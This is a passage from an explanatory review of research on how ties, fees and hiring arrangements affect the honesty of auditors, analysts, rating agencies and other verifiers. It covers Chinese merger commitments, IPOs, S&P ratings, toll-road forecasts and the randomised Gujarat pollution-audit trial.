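| Executive pay | Number of joint deals | 0.701 | −0.084 | 2.2 |
| Profit forecast | Any earlier joint deal | 0.728 | 0.404 | 0.8 |
| Profit forecast | Number of joint deals | 0.571 | 0.162 | 1.1 |

All four differences are in the direction Lin and colleagues predicted, but only one is significant. Restraint of overconfident managers is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some support, but not enough to rely on it heavily to explain the main result.

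### How the pairs came together

Nobody assigned auditors and advisers to deals at random. A large audit firm takes part in many deals, so it is more likely than a small one to have worked with any given adviser before. If large firms also attract better clients, or do better work regardless of the adviser, their deals will have higher hit rates even if the prior relationship contributes nothing.

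Li, McNichols and Raghunandan (2018), in *A two-sided matching model of the audit market for IPO firms*, found this kind of sorting in a related market, where companies going public and their auditors matched partly on the company's inherent quality. After allowing for that sorting, clients of the Big Four audit firms were still less likely to have to correct their accounts later, so both the choice of client and the auditor's own work mattered.

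Lin and colleagues' data do not separate the two. Their listed control variables describe the buyer and the deal, but not the size or reputation of the auditor or the adviser. Matching has the same weakness, since it can only pair deals on measured features. The researchers also measured little about the acquired company, whose profits decide the outcome. This may be why the model explains so little. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much better it fits than a model with no explanatory variables, is below 0.05. An average effect can be genuine even when the model fits poorly, but a poor fit leaves plenty of room for an unmeasured factor that affects both the choice of verifiers and the outcome.

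The effective sample may also be smaller than the 583 observations suggest. They come from only 197 buyers, so each buyer appears about three times. Some buyers may have made several large acquisitions, but each row could instead be one year of a three-year commitment. Rows from the same commitment share a business, an auditor and an adviser, so they are not separate tests of the partnership. Lin and colleagues report no adjustment for this. In the worst case, where all the rows for a buyer moved together, there would be only 197 independent observations, and the test statistic for a repeated partnership would fall from 2.68 to about 1.6, which is no longer significant. The correct statistic probably lies between these two values.

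### Kept promises and accurate forecasts

Even if repeated partnerships raise the hit rate, the cause may be lower targets rather than better foresight. Suppose a company's possible profits follow a bell curve with a mean of ¥100 million and a standard deviation of ¥20 million. Its sellers have about a 60% chance of meeting a promise of ¥95 million and a 69% chance of meeting one of ¥90 million. Lowering the promise by ¥5 million would produce nearly the whole gap between new and repeated pairs.

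The ratio of actual to promised profit doesn't solve this problem, because Lin and colleagues treat a higher ratio as better. A company that earns 140% of the promised profit scores higher than one that earns exactly the promised amount, even though the first company's forecast was less accurate. In the example above, the lower promise would raise the average ratio by about 6 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of the 9-point difference they found.

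A lower promise could still be more accurate. Lin and colleagues expect experienced partners to insist on reasonable targets. If a company is likely to earn about ¥100 million and its sellers first promise ¥110 million, persuading them to promise ¥100 million would make the forecast more accurate. Lowering the promise again to ¥90 million would make it less accurate while raising the hit rate further. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the size and direction of the errors and a measure of how ambitious each promise was, such as the growth it implied over past profits.

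Sellers can also reach a target by managing the company's reported earnings, for example by recording income early or putting off expenses. Lin and colleagues themselves cite Chinese research in which acquired companies did this to narrowly meet their targets. He, Li and Li (2024) found that listed buyers increased their earnings management significantly in the three years after a performance commitment, and also examined the reversal in performance that follows. If a partnership made an auditor more tolerant of earnings management, it would also raise the hit rate, so the collusion account would predict the same ten-point gap as the shared-knowledge account.

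Compensation also makes a commitment different from a plain forecast. Sellers who must hand back cash or shares if they fall short have a strong reason to keep their promise, and those who still run the company can often influence the result. According to Lin and colleagues, repeated partners may also supervise the sellers more closely after the merger. That would help the buyer by improving the result, but it wouldn't make the original prediction any better. A finance ministry that forecasts its deficit faces no such penalty, so the hit rates in Chinese mergers may not apply to its forecasts.

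The most important limit is that Lin and colleagues measured ties between verifiers but not ties to the sellers. Their result therefore gives no reason to trust a verifier with ties to the party it is checking. Some verifiers may also have had unrecorded ties to the sellers or the buyer, since two firms that often work together may do so for the same clients.

### Bankers and auditors in share offerings

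Studies of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, have also examined ties between verifiers. The company appoints an investment bank and an auditor to certify the information it gives investors. In China, the bank leads the team that includes the auditor.

*A Tale of Two Intermediaries* (He, Pittman and colleagues, 2024) found that social connections made a banker and an auditor more likely to work on the same offering. When the two were connected, the company reported higher discretionary accruals, the part of profit that rests on accounting judgements and that normal business activity does not explain. Researchers often take high levels as a sign of earnings management. These companies also performed worse after listing.

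The study covered 1,770 companies that listed between 2004 and 2016, according to *Does Guanxi Affect the IPO Process in China?*, an account from CUHK Business School, which is part of one researcher's university. Guanxi is the Chinese term for personal connections that carry mutual obligations. Companies with connected bankers and auditors had to correct misstatements more often in their first years on the market. Investors also seemed to sense a problem, since they paid less per share for the same reported profit when the auditor and banker were connected.

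Connected auditors charged higher fees and won more IPO audits afterwards. So they had a financial reason to please the banks, even without any tie to the companies they were checking.

Professional experience together can also go with worse reporting, so it is hard to argue that personal connections do harm while professional ones help. Du, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Underwriter–Auditor Relationship and Pre-IPO Earnings Management*, studied almost the same tie as Lin and colleagues: repeated joint work between an audit firm and an underwriter, the bank that sells the shares. Companies whose auditor and underwriter had a closer working relationship managed their earnings more before listing, and had more irregularities and weaker performance afterwards. The link with earnings management was stronger where the verifiers had weaker reputations or the local legal environment was poor, as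 one would expect if the two were colluding.

The underwriter's power over the auditor may explain part of the damage. *Underwriter Discourse, IPO Profit Distribution, and Audit Quality* (2024) mapped which underwriters and accounting firms in China had worked together over the previous three years and treated the best-connected underwriters as the most influential. Companies that used influential underwriters were more likely to restate their accounts in the year of listing, and they paid higher underwriting fees relative to their audit fees. The study describes underwriters as leading the listing process and influencing the choice of auditor, so an auditor who raises objections may not be chosen again. Good audit committees reduced the effect somewhat.

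These studies also compare pairs that formed by choice. Weak companies may seek out bankers and auditors who are friendly with each other, so the companies' weakness could explain some of the poor results. This objection applies equally to Lin and colleagues' favourable finding, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of results.

Ties can also weaken checking inside a single audit firm. In China, an engagement auditor leads the audit, a review auditor checks the work, and both sign the report. Chen, Chen and Xiao (2025), in *Do Social Ties Between Two Signatory Auditors Affect Audit Quality*, studied listed companies from 2004 to 2018 and found lower audit quality when the two auditors had attended the same school, came from the same region or shared an employment history. The effect was smaller if the auditors worked for a Big Four firm and larger if both were partners.

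A study from Taiwan had found that audits were better when the two partners had audited together before. Chen and colleagues applied the same measure of joint experience to the mainland data and still found that audits were worse. They suspect the results differ because of the mainland's state-owned companies and the government's control of the audit market.

### One auditor for the buyer and the target

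Sometimes one firm already audits both companies in a merger. These cases are a useful test of how much inside knowledge can help, although they involve the auditor's ties to the companies rather than a repeated partnership between verifiers.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Common auditors in M&A transactions*, examined 1,971 American acquisitions of one public company by another between 1988 and 2010. They measured how the two companies' share prices moved when the deal was announced, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. The combined return was 1.064 percentage points higher when the companies shared an auditor. For a buyer and a target of average size, that is about $105 million.

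Several details support the shared-knowledge account. The benefit was larger when the target was harder to value, for example because it spent heavily on research or had a volatile share price. It was also larger when the same local office audited both companies, which makes it easier for staff to exchange information with the clients' consent. The companies' accounts were also more comparable and showed less sign of misreporting. A partner at a Big Four firm told the researchers that auditors often introduce their clients to each other as possible merger partners. But the researchers could not observe these conversations, so they inferred the flow of information from its apparent results.

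A gain for the two companies together can hide a loss for one of them. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2016) found in *Shared auditors in mergers and acquisitions* that buyers paid a smaller premium over the market price when the two companies shared an auditor. Returns were higher for the buyers' shareholders and lower for the targets', and the deals were more likely to go through. Dhaliwal and colleagues traced these results to deals in which the same office audited both companies and the target was small. A small target is probably worth less to an audit office than the buyer, which will remain a client after the merger.

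Cai and colleagues warn that the two studies' results are hard to combine because their samples and tests differ somewhat. Both can still be right if a shared auditor makes a deal more efficient and also more favourable to the buyer. In that case, the buyer's shareholders would have more reason than the target's to trust the auditor's approval.

### Auditors who spread forecasting skills

*Auditors as a Vector for Diffusing Forecasting Knowledge* measures how close forecasts came to the actual results, which none of the studies above does. It uses the earnings forecasts that American managers publish voluntarily. Auditors do not audit these forecasts, and US law bars them from developing earnings forecasts for the companies they audit. But they may pass what they learn from one client on to another, such as a better way to plan for changes in the economy.

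The study ranked audit offices in each metropolitan area by how accurately their clients forecast earnings. Companies whose auditors had more exposure to accurate forecasters made more accurate forecasts. The link was stronger where forecasting was difficult, such as for companies with volatile share prices. It was weaker for large companies and those with especially able managers, which need less outside help.

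The evidence does not fit well with another possible explanation, that friendly auditors let managers adjust reported profit to match the forecast. Forecast accuracy was more strongly linked to past work together where the auditor's independence was less likely to be impaired. Companies whose auditor and adviser had worked together before were not more likely to beat their forecasts than to miss them. Their revenue forecasts were also more accurate, and revenue is harder to manipulate than profit.

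The result also did not seem to come from companies in the same industry having a good or bad year together, because it held up when the researchers isolated the part of an office's forecasting experience that came from other industries. This is better evidence of improved forecasting than a higher hit rate, although it concerns what one auditor learned from many clients rather than what two verifiers learned from each other.

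### What could reconcile the findings

Lin and colleagues' result may not conflict with the IPO results. If repeated partnerships made auditors more lenient, companies could overstate their profits. An IPO study would then find higher discretionary accruals and more later corrections. A study of performance commitments would find more kept promises, because reported profit determines whether the sellers have to pay. If so, repeated partnerships do the same harm in both settings, but they look beneficial in mergers because the study counts kept promises.

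But the two settings also differ in ways that could make partners behave better in a merger. A performance commitment sets a profit target in advance, so everyone can see whether the company met it. A single listed buyer hires the verifiers and has a direct interest in exposing an inflated promise. The CSRC can punish verifiers when profits fall far short of the target. In an IPO, the company selling the shares appoints the verifiers, and the buyers are scattered investors who cannot question them before the sale. Having worked together before could therefore help an auditor and adviser find problems in a merger but lead them to overlook problems in an IPO.

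The partners' relative power could also matter. Two firms that each have plenty of other work can share doubts freely, while an auditor who depends on a banker for business has a reason to keep quiet. Lin and colleagues counted both as repeated partnerships. Additional joint deals might have had only a weak effect because they increased both knowledge and dependence.

The profits companies report after their commitments end would help decide between these explanations. If repeated partners choose better companies or set more realistic promises, profits should hold up once the sellers no longer owe compensation. If the partners tolerate managed earnings, profits should fall more sharply than in deals with new pairs, because income recorded early cannot be counted again later.

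## Are forecasts more optimistic when the verifier depends on the party being checked?

The studies of Chinese mergers and share offerings compared verifiers by their ties to each other. The verifiers also took fees from a company in the deal, so those comparisons could not show how financial dependence affects a verifier's judgement. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare verifiers who depend on the reporting party to different degrees, ideally while judging the same forecast.

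Few studies manage this, because companies usually choose their verifiers. As with the Chinese pairs, an apparent effect of a tie may come from selection. The most optimistic companies may look for verifiers who are lenient or who honestly share their optimism.

### Profit forecasts in share-offer prospectuses

A company selling shares to the public can raise more money if investors expect high profits, and it pays the auditor who examines its forecast. Since this is true of every auditor in this setting, researchers have no independent auditors for comparison. They have instead asked whether forecasts are more accurate when the auditor is a large, well-known firm, which should lose more business if it approves a bad forecast.

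Malaysia required companies listing on its two main stock-market boards to publish a profit forecast. Ahmad Zaluki and Wan Hussin (2009), in *Corporate Boards, Audit Committees and Quality of Financial Disclosure in IPOs*, checked the forecasts of 235 companies that listed between 1999 and 2006. The median absolute error was 9.1%, but a few very large errors raised the mean to 23.8%. On average, profits came in 3.5% below forecast, a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 57% of the companies came within 10% of their forecast, the margin beyond which the stock exchange required an explanation.

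The largest international accounting firms audited 141 of the 235 companies. In a simple comparison, these companies' forecasts were no more accurate than the others'. Some regressions linked a large auditor to smaller errors, but the link was weak and apparently vanished in the regression with the most variables. The regressions also left out 21 companies with extreme errors. Excluding such companies is common practice, but if lax auditing shows up mainly as occasional extreme errors, those 21 may be the most informative in the sample.

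French forecasts were more optimistic. In *Corporate Governance and Management Earnings Forecast Quality*, Mnif (2009) studied 117 companies that listed in Paris between 2000 and 2004. Profits fell 13.9% short of forecast on average, and 80 companies had forecast too high. The published median error is positive, which can't be right if most errors were negative, so the exact extent of the optimism is uncertain. After allowing for features such as size and age, companies with a large auditor had errors about 11 percentage points smaller, regardless of whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Mnif concluded that the auditor's quality made no difference because this estimate was not statistically significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 points smaller to 4 points larger, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

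Results from other countries differ too. According to Mnif, Clarkson (2000) found that companies in Canada with better auditors forecast more accurately, and other researchers found the same in Hong Kong, but a study of Jordan found no effect.

The owners' stake predicted the French forecast errors better than the auditor did. For every extra 10 percentage points of the shares that founders, managers and their families kept, errors were about 8 points smaller and forecasts about 8 points less optimistic. Owners who keep their shares lose money when a disappointing result pushes the price down. Selection may also play a part, since owners who are sure of their forecast have more reason to keep their shares.

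Companies sometimes forecast too low. Jelic's *Management Forecasts and IPO Performance* cites three British studies that found forecasts in London prospectuses were too low. One motive for caution is to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. An auditor who wanted to please such a company would approve a forecast that was too low, so researchers who look only for optimism could miss the auditor's leniency.

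Jelic's own sample covers 1,600 London listings between 1981 and 2004, 29% of which came with a forecast. Companies that published one sold their shares at closer to the first trading price, so they gave away less money to the initial buyers. The auditor's reputation made no apparent difference to this. Investors seem to have cared more about whether there was a forecast than about which firm had checked it.

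The Malaysian and French studies do not correct for how companies choose their auditors, and the direction of the resulting error is unclear. Jelic describes one theory in which companies with good prospects hire high-quality auditors, and another in which companies with less favourable information do so. Large auditors would look better than they are under the first theory and worse under the second.

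### Analysts whose bank sold the shares

Investment banks employ analysts who forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares to investors. A bank that has underwritten a company's shares has earned fees from that company and usually hopes to earn more. Analysts at other banks follow the company too, which provides a comparison the prospectus studies lack.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) examined American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the lead underwriter issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms in the first month in which the rules let them comment. In the month before a recommendation, the shares recommended by underwriters' analysts had fallen by 1.6% on average, while those recommended by other analysts had risen by 4.1%.

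Investors partly discounted buy recommendations from underwriters' analysts. Share prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended buying, compared with 4.4% for other analysts. The discount was too small, because the underwriters' picks also performed worse afterwards.

Forecasts of near-term earnings show less sign of bias. In *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) studied listed companies that sold more shares. Underwriters' analysts made more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth than other analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. An analyst who inflates a forecast of this year's earnings will be embarrassed within months, but may never be embarrassed by an inflated growth forecast that covers several years.

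Lin and McNichols also found that share prices fell further after an underwriter's analyst recommended "hold" than after an unaffiliated analyst did. Investors apparently suspected that the underwriter's analyst meant "sell". Bayes' rule predicts this reaction when a verifier with ties to a company criticizes it but rarely does so.

Selection is a serious alternative explanation for the optimism. A company may hire the bank whose analysts already admire it most, and those analysts would then be more favourable than others without any pressure. *Investment Banking and Analyst Objectivity* (Kolasinski and Kothari, 2008) addresses this problem by studying mergers. When a buyer pays with its own shares, the two companies agree how many of these the target's shareholders will receive. After that, the target's shareholders gain if the buyer's share price rises. Analysts at banks advising the target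 became optimistic about the buyer only after the companies had fixed the number of shares. If these analysts had admired the buyer all along, they would have been optimistic earlier.

The optimism may not have won the banks much business. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006), in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, analysed 16,625 American share and bond offerings from 1993 to 2002 and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations raised a bank's chance of winning a deal. Companies mostly chose banks that had already underwritten their securities or lent to them. So analysts may favour a client because they expect a reward, even if they rarely get one.

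### Standard and Poor's before and after 1974

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay. Either investors or the borrower can pay for it. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare how the two agencies rated the same 797 corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

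When investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's on average. After issuers began to pay, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower credit quality.

This design deals with selection better than the prospectus studies do. Both agencies rated each bond, so a change in the kind of company issuing bonds cannot explain why the gap closed, and a recession should have affected both agencies' ratings. But the evidence comes from one change at one agency. S&P might have revised its standards at about the same time for other reasons, though an unrelated revision would be unlikely to favour the issuers with the largest expected fees.

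The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, since an investor who loses money on a default complains more loudly than one who misses out on a safe bond. Issuers may also have shared more information with an agency they were paying. We would need the default rate at each rating, before and after the change, to tell whether the higher ratings were worse forecasts.

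### Toll roads and the winning bidder's forecast

Private companies that bid to build a toll road commission a forecast of its traffic, because the tolls must repay the cost. A bidder wants a high forecast because it supports a more attractive bid. Banks that lend to the project often commission their own forecast, and they lose money if the traffic does not appear.

In *Traffic Risk in Start-Up Toll Facilities* (2002), Robert Bain and Michael Wilkins of S&P compared forecasts with actual traffic on 32 projects. Traffic was about 18% below forecast where lenders had commissioned the forecast, and about 34% below where bidders or others had. Bain's article *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic Forecasts* (2009) drew on more than 100 projects. Their first-year traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, with individual results ranging from 14% to 151%.

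The 16-point gap between lenders and others is weaker evidence than it seems that traffic consultants tell their clients what they want to hear, because honest mistakes and an auction could produce a gap of this size. We see a bidder's forecast tested only if that bidder wins, and the bidder with the highest forecast is likely to make the best offer. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose five bidders each hire an honest consultant, whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 20%. The highest of the five forecasts will be about 23% too high on average, so traffic will fall nearly a fifth short of it.

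Lenders' forecasts are also subject to selection, because a bank that receives a low forecast may refuse the loan, and then the road isn't built. This could explain part of the 18% shortfall on projects where lenders commissioned the forecasts. Separating bias from selection would require comparing actual traffic with the forecasts of losing bidders and those for projects that banks turned down, but some of those roads were never built and so have no traffic data.

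### Independent experts in Australian takeovers

When a bidder already owns at least 30% of an Australian target company, or the two share a director, the target must hire an independent expert to report whether the offer is "fair and reasonable". Many other targets hire one voluntarily. A company's value depends on its future profits, so the expert is indirectly judging a forecast. The target's board makes its own recommendation to shareholders, which readers can compare with the expert's opinion.

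*The quality of other assurance services supplied by accounting firms* (2020) examined 242 takeovers between 1997 and 2016 and found that the expert agreed with the target's board in 93.8% of them. Accounting firms agreed in 92.4% of cases and other experts in 96.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had suspected that accounting firms would agree more often, because they can hope to sell an audit or tax advice later to the target or its directors' other companies.

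These percentages imply only about 15 disagreements, 12 involving accounting firms and 3 involving other experts. Even so, the data rule out a large effect in the direction the researchers feared. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from accounting firms being 2 percentage points more likely than other experts to agree with the board to being 10 points less likely.

The comparison is weaker evidence on whether experts in general are too compliant, because the target hires the other experts too, and they may also want more work. High agreement could result from pressure on the expert, but it could equally arise because the offer was plainly good or bad, or because the board followed the expert's advice. Boards may also call in an expert when they expect support. An earlier Australian study found that targets hired experts voluntarily more often when the board wanted shareholders to reject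 the bid.

The researchers tried to correct for how companies chose their experts. They used the driving time between the head offices of the target and the nearest accounting firm, assuming that distance affects whom a company hires but not what the expert concludes. Driving time only weakly predicted the choice, so the correction is weak. With or without it, accounting firms were no more likely than other experts to agree with the board.

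Fees gave some support to the idea that accounting firms were trying to win future clients. They charged about A$123,000 on average, compared with about A$332,000 for other experts, although after adjustment only the smaller accounting firms were clearly cheaper. However, among 25 failed takeovers in which an accounting firm had acted as expert, only one target appointed that firm as its auditor within three years. No expert became auditor of the combined company after a successful bid. The researchers did not count sales of other services, such as tax advice.

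Experts with existing ties to the target provide a more direct test, and *The quality of other assurance services supplied by accounting firms* summarises two earlier studies of them. About half of the experts between 1990 and 2000 had other dealings with the target, and about a quarter were its auditor. Experts with ties agreed with the board no more often than the rest and gave narrower ranges for the company's value. The researchers treat a narrow range as a sign of quality, though one can still miss the true value. Share prices reacted less to reports from the target's auditor, so investors doubted these experts' independence even though their conclusions showed no sign of bias.

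### How long the auditor has served

An accountant who serves the same company for a long time could come to collude with its managers or to share knowledge with them, and regulators have mostly worried about collusion. A 1976 US Senate report suggested that companies might have to change accountants after a set number of years, since a long association could lead the accountant to identify with the managers' interests.

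In *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) checked whether 117 American companies that entered bankruptcy between 1996 and 1998 had received a going-concern warning in their last audit report before the bankruptcy. Auditors were less likely to have given a warning in their early years with a client than in later years.

The audit firm Deloitte had an interest in this result, because compulsory rotation would force it to give up clients. Deloitte's *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), a letter to an Australian parliamentary committee, quotes the study's conclusion that the evidence does not support rotation. Deloitte's interest explains why this study reached the committee, but it is no reason to distrust the two academics' data.

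New auditors know the business less well and still have start-up costs to recover. They may also worry that other companies will think less of them if a new client quickly dismisses them. Ignorance and dependence would both lead to more missed warnings in the early years, so this result can't be used to separate their effects.

Selection could produce the same pattern. A company heading for bankruptcy may have recently switched auditors to get a more favorable opinion, in which case the auditor is new because the company is failing. The sample also contains only companies that went bankrupt, so a long-serving auditor who warned every client would appear to have made no errors. The data show how often auditors missed a failure, but not how often they raised a false alarm.

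In *Auditor Tenure and the Ability to Meet or Beat Earnings Forecasts*, Davis, Soo and Trompeter (2009) examined whether companies used discretionary accruals to reach the earnings that stock analysts had predicted. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American audit rules, companies did this more when their auditor was in its first few years or had served for more than a dozen years. After the Act, the link with length of service disappeared.

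The earlier pattern suggests that both new and very long-serving auditors can be lenient, for different reasons. A study that fits a straight line through all lengths of service could easily find no effect, or find whichever effect is more common in its sample. This may partly explain why results conflict.

The auditors in this study checked the reported profit, not the forecast. As with the Chinese performance commitments, an auditor who lets managers inflate that profit can raise the share of forecasts that are met.

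Comparing the years before and after 2002 does not isolate the effect of the Act. The scandals that led to it also frightened managers and auditors, and Arthur Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors at about the same time. Companies chose their auditors in both periods, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of an auditor's long service from the effect of other traits of companies that keep one auditor for many years.

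### Which ties have the strongest evidence against them

The evidence of harm is strongest when the verifier is paid by the party whose prospects it is judging. In the S&P study, the payer changed, and the ratings compared were for the same bonds. The evidence is nearly as strong for underwriting ties, because several studies found analysts more favourable to their bank's clients, and the merger study makes it unlikely that selection explains all of the difference. In both cases, the studies measured more favourable opinions better than they measured later results. The evidence of poor results afterwards is clearest for the underwriters' share recommendations.

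As expected in theory, these two kinds of tie also had the largest effects when the client was valuable or mistakes were hard to prove. Underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about long-term growth than about near-term earnings, and S&P raised its ratings when the fees were larger or the bonds were riskier.

The toll-road gap is large enough to ruin a lender, but it is weaker evidence that verifiers' ties make forecasts more optimistic, because an auction would produce much of the gap even if the verifiers were independent. An investor should discount a winning bidder's forecast whichever explanation is right.

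There is little evidence that a verifier's long service does harm by itself, and some evidence that the first years are worse. The Australian studies found little sign that existing dealings, or the hope of selling other services, changed experts' conclusions, but they did not compare those conclusions with what the companies later earned. The prospectus studies cannot show whether fees bias auditors, because all the auditors received them. In all these settings, someone with an interest in the answer chose the verifier. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning environmental auditors to factories at random.

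## Which changes in hiring, pay and rechecking make verifiers more truthful?

In Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year from an auditor they chose and paid. In 2009, four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed this arrangement for 233 randomly chosen factories and left another 240 under the old rules. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors filed far fewer false reports under the new rules and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

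These auditors measured current pollution and made no forecasts. But the trial assigned factories to the new rules at random, so it avoids the selection problem that weakens most studies of companies and their auditors.

### The old rules

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

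The court had foreseen that auditors might favour the plants that paid them. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their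 auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

### What the trial changed

The new rules had four parts:

- Assignment. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the auditor it got.
- Pay. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Back-checks. A back-check is a second measurement by someone else, made to test the first verifier's report. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
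- A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Together, these changes affected every term in the inequality K > p × R, which describes when a false approval is profitable. Auditors no longer lost a client by reporting a violation, so K, the cost of refusing, fell. Back-checks raised p, the chance of exposure. The higher fee raised R by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. The increase in R was probably small, because measuring pollution properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per audit and the fee rose by only about 21,000.

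### How the researchers detected false reports

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know anyone might check their work. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and with the same methods.

For particulate matter, the fine solids in boiler smoke, auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. If plants had been cutting emissions just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

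Plants knew in advance when the auditor would visit, so some may have run more cleanly that day. A few of the apparently false readings may therefore have been accurate. Plants under the new rules probably had more reason to run cleanly for the visit, which would make the trial understate how much reporting improved.

### Effects on reports and pollution

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported nearly 85% of readings within the limit across all pollutants, while back-checkers found about 56%. The new rules closed about 80% of this 29-point gap.

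We can use these figures to roughly estimate the approval rates in Bayes' rule. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they also passed about 65% of the readings above it under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. The likelihood ratio for an approval would then have risen from about 1.5 to about 7. These estimates are uncertain, partly because pollution varies from day to day and an honest auditor will sometimes disagree with a back-checker.

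Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Auditors from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

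The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Plants at over ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in more than 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants slightly over it. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

In a parallel trial, the regulator raised its own inspections at some plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. It cited those plants for violations more often, but it did not impose costly penalties significantly more often, and pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was about half the fall from better audits, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that inspections work less well.

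### Which of the four changes mattered

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and continue to invent readings. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still compete for plants that prefer a lenient auditor. And if they were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, it would not cover the cost of an honest audit.

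The bonus and the back-checks each seem to have had a separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

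According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, the regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and back-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and put the reform into effect in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could begin colluding with auditors over time. A two-year trial may not reveal this risk, so in a permanent scheme the regulator would also have to watch for ties between verifiers.

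### Back-checking a forecast

A back-checker in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within days, but no one can measure December's sales in October. For the £10 million profit forecast, a second accountant could recompute the total, call the three customers and compare the directors' assumptions with the plans they gave their bank. This would expose the first accountant if they had skipped these checks, but it wouldn't show whether sales will grow by 5%.

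The accuracy bonus is even harder to copy. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants three times a year, and the bonus formula covered nine pollutants, so a team could take up to 405 readings a year, about 80 of which would get a back-check. A verifier of annual profit forecasts may need years to collect ten outcomes, and ten are too few to tell a good verifier from a lenient one.

Random assignment and central payment should transfer to forecasts more easily than rechecking, because they do not require anyone to remeasure the result. Some people have proposed paying AI evaluators from a similar central pool. The main drawback is that a randomly assigned verifier may know nothing about the business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where clients' books take time to learn.

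Changing only when the verifier gets paid is a weaker reform. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the agency still depends on issuers for its next job.

### Mandatory rotation

Mandatory rotation makes a company change its auditor after a set number of years. This limits how familiar the auditor and the company become, and an auditor who expects a successor to look through the files has a reason to be careful. Three former SEC chairmen argued for rotation when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it.

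Gujarat's three-year limit was a form of rotation, but false reports were common despite it. An audit firm that had to give up one plant needed to find another, and a reputation for leniency would help it do so. The trial did not test the limit, so reporting might have been worse without it.

Rotation also sacrifices knowledge. Auditors in the American bankruptcy study missed more failures in their early years with a client. In the doctoral thesis *The Auditor Selection Process*, Vandennieuwenhuysen (2024) measured how well an audit partner's past experience suited each client, and found some evidence that a closer match went with better audits. Rotating partners within a firm made the match worse, but changing partners because the client had changed audit firms did not. Vandennieuwenhuysen warns, however, that a new firm may still lack knowledge of the particular client.

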